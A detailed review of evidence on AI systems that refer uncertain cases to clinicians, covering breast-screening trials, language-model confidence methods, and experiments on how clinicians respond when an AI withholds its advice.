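The study may underestimate the AI. Men whose scans radiologists scored 1 or 2 had no biopsy, and the researchers counted them as healthy. If the AI correctly suspected cancer in one of these men, the researchers counted it as a false alarm. But they also seem to have chosen what share of scans to automate using the same data they tested it on, which tends to make the result look better than it would be on new patients.

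The same uncertainty score also meant different things at different hospitals. The best cut-off between certain and uncertain scans was 0.094 at the first hospital, 0.087 at the second and 0.037 at the third. Each cut-off classed about a third of the scans as certain.

### The MASAI trial

MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) provides the strongest evidence on AI and workload in screening because it randomly assigned women to have their mammograms read with or without AI. However, it did not test referring cases based on the AI's uncertainty. The trial enrolled 105,934 women in southwest Sweden, and the analysis included 105,915 of them.

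The AI gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10, set so that about a tenth of examinations got each score. One radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. In the control group, two radiologists read every examination without AI. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) report in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* that radiologists in the AI group saw the risk score from the start. For scores of 8 and above, they could also switch on marks around suspicious areas after reading the images without them. They were instructed to recall women in the top 1% of risk unless the finding was obviously a false alarm.

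An uncertainty rule would treat some of these women differently. When the AI was almost sure that an examination showed cancer, two radiologists in MASAI read it, with a strong prompt to recall the woman. The Dutch rule would have recalled her without any radiologist reading the examination. When the AI found an examination hard to judge and gave it a middling score, one radiologist read it in MASAI, but two would have read it under the Dutch rule. MASAI had no retained cases, since a radiologist read every examination, so it does not measure how many cancers an AI would miss if it cleared women by itself. AJMC reports that the researchers said their trial does not support replacing health professionals with AI.

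The AI group needed 61,248 readings and the control group 109,692, a reduction of 44.2%. That is 1.15 readings per woman instead of 2.07. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, an earlier safety analysis by Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, explains that the count includes readings at consensus meetings. Almost all of the reduction comes from the study design, because nine in ten examinations had one reader instead of two.

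Nobody could know in advance whether the women with one reader would be worse off. The main outcome was the number of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening did not find and doctors diagnosed before the next screening or within two years of the last one. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) gives the final results.

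| | AI-supported reading | Double reading without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The trial was designed to show that AI-supported reading led to at most 20% more interval cancers. The best estimate was 12% fewer, with a margin of error from 35% fewer to 18% more. The result met the target but does not establish that AI-supported reading reduced interval cancers. The AI group also had fewer invasive interval cancers (75 against 89) and fewer that had grown beyond 2 cm or spread locally (38 against 48), though the researchers present these differences only as descriptions.

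The rise in sensitivity is hard to interpret because it counts every extra cancer found at screening as a success. Sensitivity is the number of cancers found at screening divided by all the cancers known so far, so any extra cancer found raises it. Radiologists with AI found 76 more cancers at screening, but the rates in the table correspond to about 82 interval cancers in the AI group and 93 in the control group, a fall of only about 11. If all 76 would otherwise have appeared within two years, the fall should have been much larger. Some of the others would probably have been found at the next screening, so finding them early may still have helped, but some might never have caused any harm.

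The trial also can't separate the effect of the routing from that of the AI's scores and marks. Removing a second reader probably doesn't increase cancer detection by itself, so the extra detections most likely came from the scores and marks. A trial of routing alone would have to hide these from radiologists. An automated system that shows radiologists nothing about the referred cases, as in the Dutch simulation, might save work without finding any more cancers.

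The conditions were favourable in other ways. Nearly all of the 16 radiologists had more than five years' experience, all images came from one make of machine, and the trial covered a single round of screening. Radiologists knew which group they were reading for because they rolled a die before each session to decide.

### PRAIM

PRAIM was closer than MASAI to referral by uncertainty, because its software gave no advice on uncertain examinations. It was also larger and covered 119 radiologists and five makes of machine. But radiologists chose when to use the software, which makes the results harder to trust.

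After adjustment, Eisemann and colleagues estimate that screening found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.7 in the control group, an increase of 17.6%, with a margin of error from 6% to 31%. The recall rate was 37.4 per 1,000 in the AI group and 38.3 in the control group, a difference that could be due to chance.

The adjustment had to correct for large differences between the groups. Some radiologists used the AI viewer to get quickly through the examinations tagged normal, then switched to their usual software for the rest, which left the control group with more than its share of suspicious examinations. The radiologists who used the AI viewer most may also have differed from the others. In the raw data, the AI group had the higher recall rate, at 44.5 per 1,000 against 38.4. The researchers corrected for this by giving most weight to examinations that were about equally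 likely to have ended up in either group. They also tested a fake intervention that should have had no effect. Its estimated effect was close to zero (0.8%), but the margin of error was about 10 percentage points either way. The evidence that detection rose is fairly convincing, but the size of the increase is less certain than it would be in a randomised trial.

More than half of the additional cancers in PRAIM were ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form that has not spread beyond the milk ducts. Detection of in situ cancers rose from 0.8 to 1.4 per 1,000, while detection of invasive cancers rose from 4.8 to 5.2. In MASAI, 23 of the 76 extra cancers were in situ. Some in situ cancers would never become dangerous, so PRAIM's gain in useful detections is probably smaller than 17.6%. Data on interval cancers were not yet available.

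The best available estimate of what automation would do comes from recalculating PRAIM's results as if every examination tagged normal had been closed automatically. Radiologists would do 56.7% fewer readings. Detection would still be 16.7% higher than in the control group, and recalls would be 15.0% lower, because radiologists had recalled many healthy women whose examinations were tagged normal. In the AI group, they recalled 1,905 such women, of whom 20 had cancer.

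Those 20 cancers may understate the loss. Radiologists in the control group, who did not see the software's tag, found 25 cancers in 107,164 examinations that it had classed as normal. Radiologists in the AI group found 20 in 154,891, but would have found about 36 at the control group's rate. The tag may have made them less careful, so that they missed some cancers they would otherwise have found. Alternatively, radiologists who noticed something suspicious in a tagged examination may have switched to the other viewer, which would have moved the cancer into the control group. With so few cancers, chance could also explain much of the difference.

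Even at the higher rate, the loss would be about 0.2 cancers per 1,000 examinations closed, compared with a gain of about 1 per 1,000 women from using the software as a whole. But most of that gain comes from the alerts on suspicious examinations, which a programme could use without closing any examinations automatically. A programme deciding whether to automate should therefore compare the loss with the readings and false alarms that automatic closing would avoid.

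Automatic clearing would also change the mix of examinations that radiologists read. In PRAIM, cancer was more than twice as common among the examinations not tagged normal (about 14 per 1,000) as among all examinations. Radiologists who read only examinations not tagged normal might become better at spotting cancer, recall more women, or both. The recalculation does not account for either effect.

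Figures from Denmark also suggest that AI can reduce work in routine screening without increasing errors. According to the review *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*, cancer detection in the Danish programme rose from 7.0 to 8.2 per 1,000 with AI-assisted reading, while false alarms fell from 2.39% to 1.63% and workload fell by 33.5%. The comparison was not randomised, so other changes in the programme could have contributed.

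### Examinations and minutes

A 38% cut in examinations probably saves less than 38% of working time, because the examinations that an AI finds easy are usually quick for a radiologist too, and those that remain take longer. Verboom's team did not measure reading time, and RSNA reports that Verboom wants a prospective trial to measure how much time the method would save. Leibig and colleagues also counted examinations, Fransen and colleagues counted scans, and the MASAI team counted readings.

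PRAIM measured reading time, though only in the AI group. Radiologists spent an average of 39 seconds on an examination tagged normal and 67 seconds on any other. Normal-tagged examinations made up 59% of the total in that group, so they took about 46% of the reading time, which is the most that closing them automatically could save.

If the same ratio applied to the Dutch simulation, a 38% cut in examinations would save about 26% of reading time. This estimate is rough because the Dutch AI was also confident about some suspicious examinations, which take longer to read than normal ones, and because the tags in PRAIM may have made radiologists faster. If they did, the easy examinations would take up more of radiologists' time in a clinic without AI, and removing them would save more.

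Radiologists also spend time in consensus conferences. In German screening, an examination goes to a conference if either reader finds it suspicious, and at least three radiologists normally take part. About 12% of examinations in PRAIM went to one. Automatic clearing would have reduced these conferences by only 19%, so it would save a smaller share of total working time than of reading time. Alerts also add some work. The median time for an examination with an alert was 99 seconds, more than three times that for one with neither a tag nor an alert.

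A British simulation shows a similar gap between the share of readings replaced and the time saved. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* estimates that replacing the second of the two standard readers of every mammogram with Google's system would cut reading time by 32% and raise cancer detection by 17.7%. The saving is probably below half partly because people have to settle disagreements between the AI and the first reader.

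AI advice does not necessarily make radiologists faster. *ESR Essentials*, a set of recommendations from the European Society of Breast Imaging, cites an experiment in which radiologists took 146 seconds per case without AI and 149 seconds with it, although their accuracy improved slightly. In MASAI, radiologists could look at the AI's marks on about 30% of examinations. The trial eliminated second readings of lower-risk examinations, which tend to be quick. Both points suggest that it saved less than 44% of radiologists' time.

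Technical failures can reduce the saving further. Fransen and colleagues left out scans that their software could not process, and noted that this would exaggerate the benefit if radiologists need longer for such scans. In MASAI, the software failed on 342 examinations, fewer than 1% of the AI group, and these went back to standard reading.

The table compares the five studies. In the simulations, the referral rate is the share of cases that the AI leaves to radiologists.

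| Study | Setting | Design | Referral rate | Change in error | Reading time measured? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verboom's team | Breast screening, Netherlands | Simulation on past examinations | 61.9% | About the same as double reading: 6.6 against 6.7 cancers found and 23.7 against 23.9 women recalled per 1,000 | No |
| Leibig and colleagues | Breast screening, Germany | Simulation on past examinations | About 35%, for one of two readers | Compared with one radiologist, sensitivity up 2.6 points and specificity up 1.0 | No |
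| Fransen and colleagues | Prostate MRI, Netherlands and Norway | Simulation on past scans | 80%, 90% and 100% at the three hospitals | Sensitivity at least maintained, with specificity allowed to fall by 10 points | No |
| MASAI | Breast screening, Sweden | Randomised trial | None; one radiologist read low and intermediate risks, two read high risks | Interval cancers 1.55 against 1.76 per 1,000, with the same specificity | No |
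| PRAIM | Breast screening, Germany | Observational study in routine care | None; radiologists read every examination | 6.7 against 5.7 cancers found and 37.4 against 38.3 women recalled per 1,000 | Yes, in the AI group |

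## Do language models that diagnose refer the right cases?

The image classifiers described so far compute a probability for each possible answer, which a referral rule can use directly. Language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can read a patient's notes, request tests and name any disease, but they write their diagnoses as text, without a probability. Developers can get a probability in several ways, but all of them can give misleading results.

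### Getting a confidence figure

The simplest way to get a confidence score, such as 95 out of 100, is to ask the model to give one after its diagnosis. *Just how sure are you?* (2026) calls this the most practical method because it needs no access to the model's internals, but notes that the scores are poorly calibrated unless developers train the model further.

Sometimes a model's stated confidence hardly varies. *Diagnosing Verbalized Confidence in a Medical Vision-Language Model for Selective Prediction* (Sinhal, Sinhal and colleagues, 2026) tested MedGemma, an open medical model that reads images and text, on classifying 10,004 image patches of bowel tissue. The model gave 96% of them the same confidence, and correct answers were no more likely than wrong ones to receive a higher value (it scored 0.499, where 0.5 is chance). Gemma-3, the general model from which MedGemma derives, used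 nine values and scored 0.70. A restructured prompt made MedGemma's stated confidence useful too, so the original prompt, which the researchers had chosen for classification performance alone, was partly to blame. Neither model classified even half of the patches correctly, so neither was fit for clinical use.

A second method uses the probabilities that a language model computes as it writes. The model produces text in small pieces called tokens and assigns a probability to each possible next token, so developers can read off the probability of the tokens that spell the diagnosis. But this is the probability of a particular wording. If a model will write either "heart attack" or "myocardial infarction", with equal probability, each phrase gets 50%, although both name the same disease. *CLSGen* (2026) adds that the figure depends on how the model splits words into tokens and doesn't reflect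 its full reasoning. *Just how sure are you?* cites evidence that token probabilities also become less reliable after a model is trained with human feedback to be a helpful assistant.

Tang and Chen (2026), in *OmniMed-Jev*, measured how far a model's confidence can differ from its accuracy. They trained two versions of one medical model on the same images. One wrote its answers as text, and the other gave a probability for each option on a list. The two were about equally accurate at classifying images and at finding abnormalities on chest X-rays. When Tang and Chen reconstructed probabilities from the text version, its confidence differed from its accuracy by an average of 26 percentage points on classification and 30 on chest X-rays. For the other version, the gaps were 8 points and 1 point. That version also learned from more labels per image, so the output format may not explain the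 whole difference. On classification, the text version separated right from wrong answers about as well as the other version, so its problem there was mostly calibration.

Developers can also run the same case through the model several times and count how often the diagnosis is the same. This worked for MedGemma where stated confidence had failed. Sinhal and colleagues compared its answers to five versions of the prompt and referred the patches with the least agreement. Averaged over referral rates, accuracy on the retained patches was 12 percentage points higher than with random referral on one set of patches and 11 points higher on another. But the method takes several times as much computing, and a model can repeat a mistake every time. Sinhal and colleagues cite a study by Sadanandan and Behzadan in which a medical model answered reworded questions consistently 98.5% of the time while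 barely using the image.

The last common method is to have a second model judge the first one's answer. Researchers often grade diagnoses this way, but they give the judge the true diagnosis for comparison, as in the grading prompt of *Each Insufficient in Its Own Way* (2026). With a new patient, the judge has only the same record as the first model and may make the same mistake. ASPIRE trains a separate component to estimate whether a model's answers are correct. In *DoC*, Ge, Cortez and Alemzadeh (2026) tested it on two sets of medical conversations, and it chose correctly between answering and holding back in 58% of decisions on one set and 42% on the other. The judge and the diagnostic component were both adaptations of one small language model, so a larger or more independent judge might do better.

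Testoni and Calixto (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, found that the reliability of a language model's uncertainty depends on the clinical specialty and question type, so results from one kind of case may not carry over to another.

### Do models abstain without a threshold?

A developer might prefer to skip the number and let the model decline. Tests published in 2026 suggest that models rarely decline when allowed to.

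In *CLEAR*, Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026) gave 17 language models multiple-choice medical questions, replacing the correct answer with "None of the above", "I don't know" or "I need assistance". On difficult real cases from the medical journal *JAMA*, GPT-5.2 chose "None of the above" about 50% of the time, "I don't know" 25% and "I need assistance" 20%, when each was the option offered. The rest of the time, it picked a wrong diagnosis. On average, the models chose "I need assistance", the option closest to a referral, least often. Larger models were better at finding the right answer when it was there, but their advantage in abstaining was smaller, so the gap between the two abilities generally grew with size. GPT-5.2 was the strongest model tested, but newer ones have since replaced it.

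Machcha, Yerra and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Abstain*, removed necessary information from questions and added an option to abstain. Human reviewers thought abstaining was right for 78% of the altered questions they checked. The models abstained on only 13% of the questions where reviewers thought they should, although 71% of their abstentions were justified. The 13% and 71% match 5 out of 38 and 5 out of 7, so the sample may have been very small. Asking models to reason step by step made little difference. Cocchieri, Ragazzi and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs (Almost) Never Abstain Under Medical Uncertainty*, found that models rarely abstained even when the researchers hid the question.

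These tests probably exaggerate the problem for clinics. An exam question normally has a right answer among its options, so choosing the most plausible one is usually a good strategy. The tests also alter the questions, so they can't measure how often a model would abstain on ordinary cases it gets wrong.

A model that fails to abstain may still produce a useful uncertainty score. Machcha and colleagues built conformal sets from the probabilities of the answer options, and accuracy tended to be lower where the sets were larger. It is therefore safer to have separate software compare a score with a threshold and make the referral than to leave the decision to the model.

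### Decision2Care

Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested a design of this kind in *Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents*. Their system, Decision2Care, reads a patient's record and answers questions with fixed options, such as whether to order a particular blood test now, by giving each option a probability. It writes no text. Ordinary software then carries out the most probable action and adds the result to the record. The process repeats until the most probable action is to make a final diagnosis.

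The team ran the system on the records of 546 emergency admissions to a Boston hospital, each for one of 12 diseases. After each work-up, the system answered a yes-or-no question: was the proposed diagnosis the main diagnosis for this admission? The team used the probability of "yes" as the system's confidence and referred every case below 0.70.

| | Retained | Referred | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admissions | 269 | 277 | 546 |
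| Wrong diagnoses | 4 | 67 | 71 |
| Error rate | 1.5% | 24% | 13% |

The threshold would have sent 94% of the model's errors to a clinician, along with 210 correct diagnoses. The researchers had set it so that the model kept about half of the cases, and they say a hospital would need to validate it on its own patients.

Appendicitis accounts for much of this success. The system retained 130 of the 148 patients with appendicitis and was right about all 130. Of the other 398 patients, it retained only 139 (35%) and was wrong about 2.9% of those. A hospital with fewer easy cases should therefore expect more referrals, more errors among the retained cases, or both.

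The single question worked about as well as agreement across repeated answers. Bao's team ran a rival system, MIRA-v2, five times per patient with each of three language models. MIRA-v2 made 3, 5 or 9 errors, depending on the model, among the 269 patients for whom its five diagnoses agreed most. Running MIRA-v2 five times on all 546 patients cost between $103 and $399, compared with $1.31 for Decision2Care.

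### Four confident errors

Decision2Care stores every question, probability and finding, so the researchers could remove or add a result and repeat the diagnosis. They did this for the four errors among the retained cases. All four patients had gallbladder or pancreatic disease, and in each case one imaging report had raised the system's confidence from below 0.5 to above 0.7.

One patient had pancreatitis caused by gallstones. The ultrasound report described the findings as "compatible with acute cholecystitis", an inflamed gallbladder, and the system gave that as its diagnosis. It had not ordered lipase or amylase, the blood tests used to diagnose pancreatitis. When the researchers added the lipase result from the hospital's records, the system still gave the wrong diagnosis, but its confidence fell to 0.62, low enough that it would have referred the patient.

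The other three patients did have cholecystitis. The system diagnosed one with gallstones but no inflammation, one with a blocked bile duct and one with bleeding in the abdomen. When the researchers removed the imaging report, the system diagnosed all three correctly. Whether the bleeding diagnosis was an error is debatable, because the scan was taken the day after the patient's gallbladder operation and described a collection of blood. The hospital had recorded the reason for the operation as the main diagnosis.

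The pancreatitis case exposes a weakness of any confidence score, which can reflect only the evidence the system has collected. The researchers tested this more widely by withholding or changing evidence. When they withheld the patient's history, overall accuracy fell from 86.5% to 59.4%, but the system retained fewer cases (35% instead of 50%) and correctly diagnosed 97.5% of them. Misleading evidence was more dangerous. When they replaced the decisive test results with normal ones, the system referred about 96% of cases, as a doctor would want, but misdiagnosed roughly one in six of the few it retained.

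### Waiting for more information

The patient with pancreatitis needed a blood test, and a doctor with the same incomplete record might also have believed the ultrasound report. This kind of uncertainty requires more evidence, whoever makes the diagnosis. The prompt in *Each Insufficient in Its Own Way* targets it by asking the model, before it answers, to estimate the probability that the available information is enough for a correct answer.

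DoC, a system built by Ge, Cortez and Alemzadeh, learns when to give a diagnosis during a conversation between an emergency crew, the patient and bystanders. After every two utterances, it either names a diagnosis or outputs "defer", which means it waits for more of the conversation. It doesn't refer the case to anyone, because the crew already has it, and it can change its answer two utterances later.

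The training conversations came with a final diagnosis but no record of when it became clear, so the researchers used the earliest point from which a diagnostic model was right in at least 6 of 8 attempts until the end of the conversation. They trained DoC on these points and then refined it with rewards for committing early, being right the first time and staying right. A correct first diagnosis earned 1 point, a wrong one lost 4.5, and never giving one lost 1.5. On these scores alone, giving a diagnosis is better than never giving one if it has more than about a 55% chance of being right.

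On 60 transcripts of simulated emergencies, DoC's first diagnosis was right 77% of the time and came after about 22% of the conversation. Claude Opus 5, a general-purpose model with no special training for the task, was right 83% of the time. On 69 conversations from medical history-taking exams, DoC's first diagnosis was right only 51% of the time.

Ge and colleagues also gave the 60 emergency transcripts to a clinician certified as an emergency medical technician. The clinician's first diagnosis was right in 68% of cases, compared with 75% for DoC. After the whole conversation, the clinician was right in 90% and DoC in 80%. The clinician then rated DoC's sequence of answers as helpful in 35 cases, neutral in 5 and harmful in 20. With only one clinician, the comparison is only suggestive, but it fits the idea that a model can be useful early and a person more reliable once more information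 is available.

Waiting delays treatment but takes none of a clinician's time, and it helps only if more evidence is on its way. Referral takes a clinician's time, and it helps if the clinician can interpret the evidence better or obtain evidence that the system can't. A system that can't refer will never get help with a case that remains unclear after every test. If it can refer but can't wait, it will send doctors cases that a routine blood test would have settled.

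### When the model outperforms the doctor

Some models now diagnose better than physicians, so it is harder to assume that referral will reduce errors. Bao and colleagues cite three comparisons published in 2026. Nori and colleagues, in *Sequential diagnosis with language models*, found that a system simulating a panel of doctors was more accurate than generalist physicians on published case records and emergency visits. Brodeur and colleagues reported that a language model outperformed physicians on reasoning tasks, including second opinions on 76 emergency cases. Ferber and colleagues found that MIRA, the forerunner of MIRA-v2, was at least as good as physicians who had the same information.

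The results Bao's team quotes from these studies are averages, so they don't show how physicians performed on the cases the models were least certain about.

Decision2Care misdiagnosed 24% of the 277 patients it referred, so referring them would reduce errors only if clinicians misdiagnosed fewer. Only a rough comparison is possible because no clinician diagnosed those patients. In the MIRA study, four board-certified physicians worked up 290 admissions from the benchmark that supplied most of Decision2Care's cases, and 22% of their diagnoses were wrong. With the same mix of diseases, Decision2Care would have misdiagnosed about 15%.

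| Clinicians' error rate on referred patients | Clinicians' errors | Errors including the 4 retained |
|---|---|---|
| No referral | – | 71 |
| 10% | 28 | 32 |
| 22% | 62 | 66 |
| 30% | 83 | 87 |

If physicians erred on 22% of the referred patients, referral would prevent only 5 errors and lead to 277 extra work-ups. If they erred on 30%, referral would add 16 errors. The higher rate is plausible because the 22% is an average that includes easy cases, and doctors in the imaging studies also made more errors where the AI was uncertain. But the physicians in the MIRA study questioned a simulated patient that was instructed to limit what it disclosed, so doctors might do better with real patients.

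The closest direct evidence concerns predicting death. Three intensive care clinicians and the Decision2Care system estimated the survival of 72 patients, who were deliberately chosen to include many of the system's errors. The system was wrong about 90-day survival for 33 patients. For 20 of these, at least two of the three clinicians were also wrong, so a majority vote of the clinicians would have corrected at most 13 of the 33 errors. However, the system may not have been uncertain about the patients it got wrong, and clinicians who took over its uncertain cases could also overturn some of its correct predictions.

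Referral can still help because a clinician can gather information that the written record lacks. Studies that compare models with doctors usually give both the same record, which removes one of the doctor's main advantages. A doctor can press on the patient's abdomen, ask a new question, or look again at a scan when the report doesn't fit. Decision2Care reads the radiologist's report but not the images, so it could not have checked the four reports that misled it. Ge and colleagues note that emergency crews often don't say aloud what they see, such as a patient's skin colour or the monitor readings, so a system that works from transcripts never receives this information. Referral is therefore more likely to help if the clinician examines the patient than if they only reread the record.

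Accountability is another reason. Bao and colleagues cite the view that accountability should depend on what each party can know and control, and an American Medical Association proposal to share responsibility among the developer, the hospital and the clinician. A doctor told only that the system is uncertain knows little about how the case went wrong, so a log of findings and probabilities would help. But accountability isn't specific to uncertain cases, because someone also has to answer for the 269 diagnoses that Decision2Care would have kept, including the four that were wrong.

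## What do clinicians do when the system declines to advise?

Most referral simulations reuse decisions that clinicians made without AI, so they assume that clinicians who know the system has abstained decide as they would without it. The breast screening simulations from the Netherlands and Germany rely on this assumption. *On the Limits of Selective AI Prediction* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) cites three medical studies from 2022 and 2023 that also make it.

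The assumption could fail even if clinicians reason perfectly, because an abstention can be evidence about the patient. Suppose half of 1,000 patients have a disease, and a system withholds its prediction for 10% of the sick patients and 20% of the healthy ones. It withholds 150 predictions, 50 of them about sick patients, so a clinician who knows these rates should lower the probability of disease from 50% to 33%. An abstention can also raise the probability, as the absence of a "normal" tag did in PRAIM. Clinicians probably seldom know these rates for the system they use, so they have to guess what an abstention means.

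Giacchetta, Bogani and colleagues (2026), in *Should I stay or should I show?*, make a formal assumption similar to the no-system assumption. They work out when to show people extra information, such as a model's prediction. The value of showing it is the person's chance of error without the information minus the chance of error with it, and the best rule shows it in the cases where this value is highest. To estimate the two error rates, they assume that each decision depends only on the information the person receives in that episode. This excludes clinicians whose decisions are influenced by having noticed when the system tends to decline. But the method needs real decisions made both with and without the information. A hospital that collected the "withheld" decisions with the actual message on the screen would measure at least part of the message's effect.

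Researchers still often use simulations to test systems that hide poor predictions, because a randomised trial of every design would be slow and expensive. Brown, Wrenn and colleagues (2026), in *Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions*, used records from emergency departments at two American hospitals. A second model hid predictions that were likely to be wrong or uncertain. The simulated clinicians accepted a visible prediction only if it meant that the patient was worse off than they had thought. They always accepted such predictions for certain high-risk patients, such as the elderly, and 20% of the time for the rest. When the AI was more accurate than the clinicians, clinicians who used it with poor predictions hidden did better than clinicians alone.

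Under these rules, the AI can only add warnings to the clinician's own, so hiding a prediction can never make the clinician miss something they would have caught alone. A simulation built this way can't detect such misses. Brown and colleagues say that more research on clinicians' trust and thinking would be needed if a real system hid predictions.

### The respiratory failure experiment

Jabbour and colleagues tested the no-system assumption with 259 clinicians. Unless stated otherwise, the results below come from the revised and retitled version of their paper.

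The 45 written cases described real patients whom an academic hospital had admitted with acute respiratory failure. At least four physicians had reviewed each patient's record to decide whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), a combination of these, or none. The clinicians in the experiment saw each patient's history, examination findings, laboratory results and chest X-ray. They rated the likelihood of each condition from 0 to 100 and chose treatments: antibiotics for pneumonia, diuretics for heart failure, and steroids for COPD.

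Each clinician assessed nine cases, the first three without AI. For the other six, 125 clinicians saw the AI's predictions for all three conditions. The remaining 134 also saw the AI's predictions, but in three of the six cases the message "the model defers to you" replaced at least one of them.

The AI made 135 predictions, one for each condition in each patient. The researchers selected 28 to withhold, and these were right 10% of the time on average. The other 107 were right 91% of the time, and both groups saw them. The table covers only decisions about the 28 conditions with poor predictions.

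| | No AI | Poor prediction shown | Prediction withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment accuracy | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Sick patients left untreated (misses) | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Healthy patients treated (false alarms) | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Diagnostic accuracy | 63% | 53% | 62% |
| Missed diagnoses | 39% | 44% | 46% |
| False diagnoses | 28% | 44% | 21% |

"Sick" and "healthy" here refer to the condition in question, since every patient was ill.

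In treatment decisions, withholding the AI's advice removed almost all the extra false alarms but none of the extra misses, so accuracy recovered only 5 of the 12 percentage points it had lost. The misses must have had different causes in the two groups. Clinicians who saw a wrongly low pneumonia score may have believed it, but those who saw only the message were not shown a score.

The increase in untreated patients was statistically significant in both groups. Treatment accuracy was lower with withholding than without AI (55% against 62%). That difference was not statistically significant, but a 7-point gap doesn't suggest a full recovery. All the reported tests compare a group with the no-AI cases, so they don't establish whether 55% is reliably better than 50%.

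Jabbour's team preregistered diagnostic accuracy as their main outcome and chose the number of participants to detect a fall in it. The revised paper reports treatment results in the main text and diagnostic results in an appendix. Withholding looks considerably better when judged on diagnosis. Accuracy was almost back to its level without AI, and there were fewer false diagnoses than without AI. Missed diagnoses rose by 7 points, but this could be due to chance. The paper's first version showed much the same pattern, with diagnostic accuracies of 66%, 56% and 64%.

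The strongest evidence for extra misses comes from treatment decisions, which were not the study's main outcome, so it deserves less weight. Treatment decisions affect patients more directly than diagnoses do, but they are harder to score. The researchers counted a treatment as correct only if the patient had the matching condition. A doctor who gives antibiotics because pneumonia is possible may be acting sensibly, but this counted as a false alarm if the patient turned out not to have it. This may be why false alarms were more common for treatment than for diagnosis even without AI.

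Withholding some predictions didn't seem to stop clinicians from using the others. For the 107 good predictions, treatment accuracy was 76% without AI, 81% for clinicians who saw every prediction and 83% for those who sometimes saw the message. Weighting the two sets of predictions by size gives an overall treatment accuracy of roughly 73% without AI, 75% with every prediction shown and 77% with some withheld. A hospital might reasonably prefer to withhold some predictions, provided it knows which errors remain.

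### Order, selection and sample

The cases without AI always came first, so clinicians might have missed more conditions in the later cases because they were hurrying or tired, whatever was on the screen. Misses rose by almost the same amount in both groups, as expected if order were the cause. But the whole survey took a median of about 20 minutes, and false alarms did not rise in the group with withheld predictions. A third group that assessed all nine cases without AI would have shown whether order caused the rise in misses. The comparison between showing and withholding predictions is more reliable because the researchers assigned clinicians to those two groups at random.

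The appendix also reports that, because of a fault in the survey, some clinicians saw the same patient twice, first without AI and later with it. Leaving out the second appearance did not change the results. The researchers also excluded 13 people who had finished unusually quickly at an odd hour and did not reply when asked to confirm their medical training. Neither problem seems likely to explain the findings.

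A more serious limitation is that the researchers chose which predictions to withhold using the true diagnoses, which no system has when a patient arrives, so nearly all the withheld predictions were wrong. Real uncertainty scores also flag many correct predictions. Decision2Care, for example, was right about 76% of the patients it would have referred. Withholding those predictions would mostly deprive clinicians of correct answers, so the experiment probably overstates the benefit of withholding predictions rather than showing them.

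This affects the comparison with no AI less directly, because a clinician who sees only the message can't tell whether the hidden prediction was right. But the choice of cases still matters, because the patients an AI gets wrong are not always the ones it is uncertain about, and clinicians might respond differently to the message when a case is obviously difficult.

The sample of patients was also small. Only about half of the 28 affected conditions were present, so the miss rates rest on roughly 14 diagnoses, although many clinicians judged each one. The margins of error for the share of patients left untreated run from 22% to 42% without AI and from 31% to 53% when the AI withheld its advice. The cases were vignettes, so the clinicians could not examine the patient or order another test, and mistakes harmed no one. Each clinician saw the message in only three cases. A doctor who saw it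 every day might learn to ignore it or to interpret it correctly.

### Training and experience with AI

Jabbour's team also divided the clinicians by medical training and by whether they had used AI in practice. These comparisons are exploratory, since the groups were too small to test the differences and the team ran no such tests.

Wrong advice reduced treatment accuracy more among the 70 nurse practitioners and physician assistants, whose training is shorter than a doctor's, than among the 189 physicians. The first group's accuracy fell from 66% to 48% when they saw the wrong advice, and was 61% when the system withheld it. Physicians' accuracy fell from 62% to 52% when they saw it, and was 54% when the system withheld it. Withholding helped the first group more, mainly because it prevented false alarms. Misses changed similarly in both groups, rising by about 10 points with withholding.

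The 78 clinicians who had used AI before seemed to cope better with the message when deciding on treatment. They left 35% of sick patients untreated without AI and 37% with withholding, while the share among the others rose from 30% to 43%. The groups differed less in diagnosis, where misses rose from 40% to 45% among the experienced clinicians and from 39% to 47% among the others. The experienced clinicians were also older and more likely to be physicians, so the difference in treatment may not be due to their having learned what an abstention means by using AI.

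### Wildlife photographs

An earlier experiment found that telling people an AI had deferred made them more accurate. In *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, Elizabeth Bondi and colleagues asked 198 online participants whether photographs from automatic cameras in the Serengeti contained an animal. Each person judged 80 photographs on which the AI had deferred. Twenty came with no message, 20 with a notice that the AI had deferred, 20 with the AI's prediction, and 20 with both.

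Participants were right 58.4% of the time with no message and 61.9% of the time with the notice alone. The reported averages imply that they were right about 59% of the time with both the notice and the prediction, and between 56% and 57% of the time with the prediction alone. Showing the doubtful prediction therefore removed most of the notice's benefit.

The prediction did harm because people and the AI tended to fail on the same photographs. When the AI was right, participants had usually reached the same answer already, and seeing the prediction raised their accuracy by only 5.1 points. When it was wrong, they were close to guessing and easier to sway, and the prediction lowered their accuracy by 8.7 points.

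These two figures imply that showing the prediction would help if the AI were right on more than about 63% of the photographs. Bondi's team had chosen photographs so that the AI was right on exactly half. It was right on 57.7% of all the photographs on which it deferred, and at that rate the loss from showing predictions would be less than 1 point. The case for withholding advice therefore depends heavily on how often the advice is wrong. If clinicians respond as these participants did, hiding the predictions of a diagnostic system that is right on about three quarters of the cases it refers could easily cause more errors than it prevents.

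The results contradict those of Jabbour and colleagues less directly than they seem to. Participants knew that an AI was involved and saw its messages on other photographs, so the photographs without a message don't show how they would have done with no system. The question about each photograph also had only one part, so the AI's opinion was either fully shown or fully hidden, whereas clinicians in the respiratory cases usually saw predictions for one or two conditions beside the message about another. Finally, the main results for the photographs are overall accuracies, which could hide a shift from false alarms to misses.

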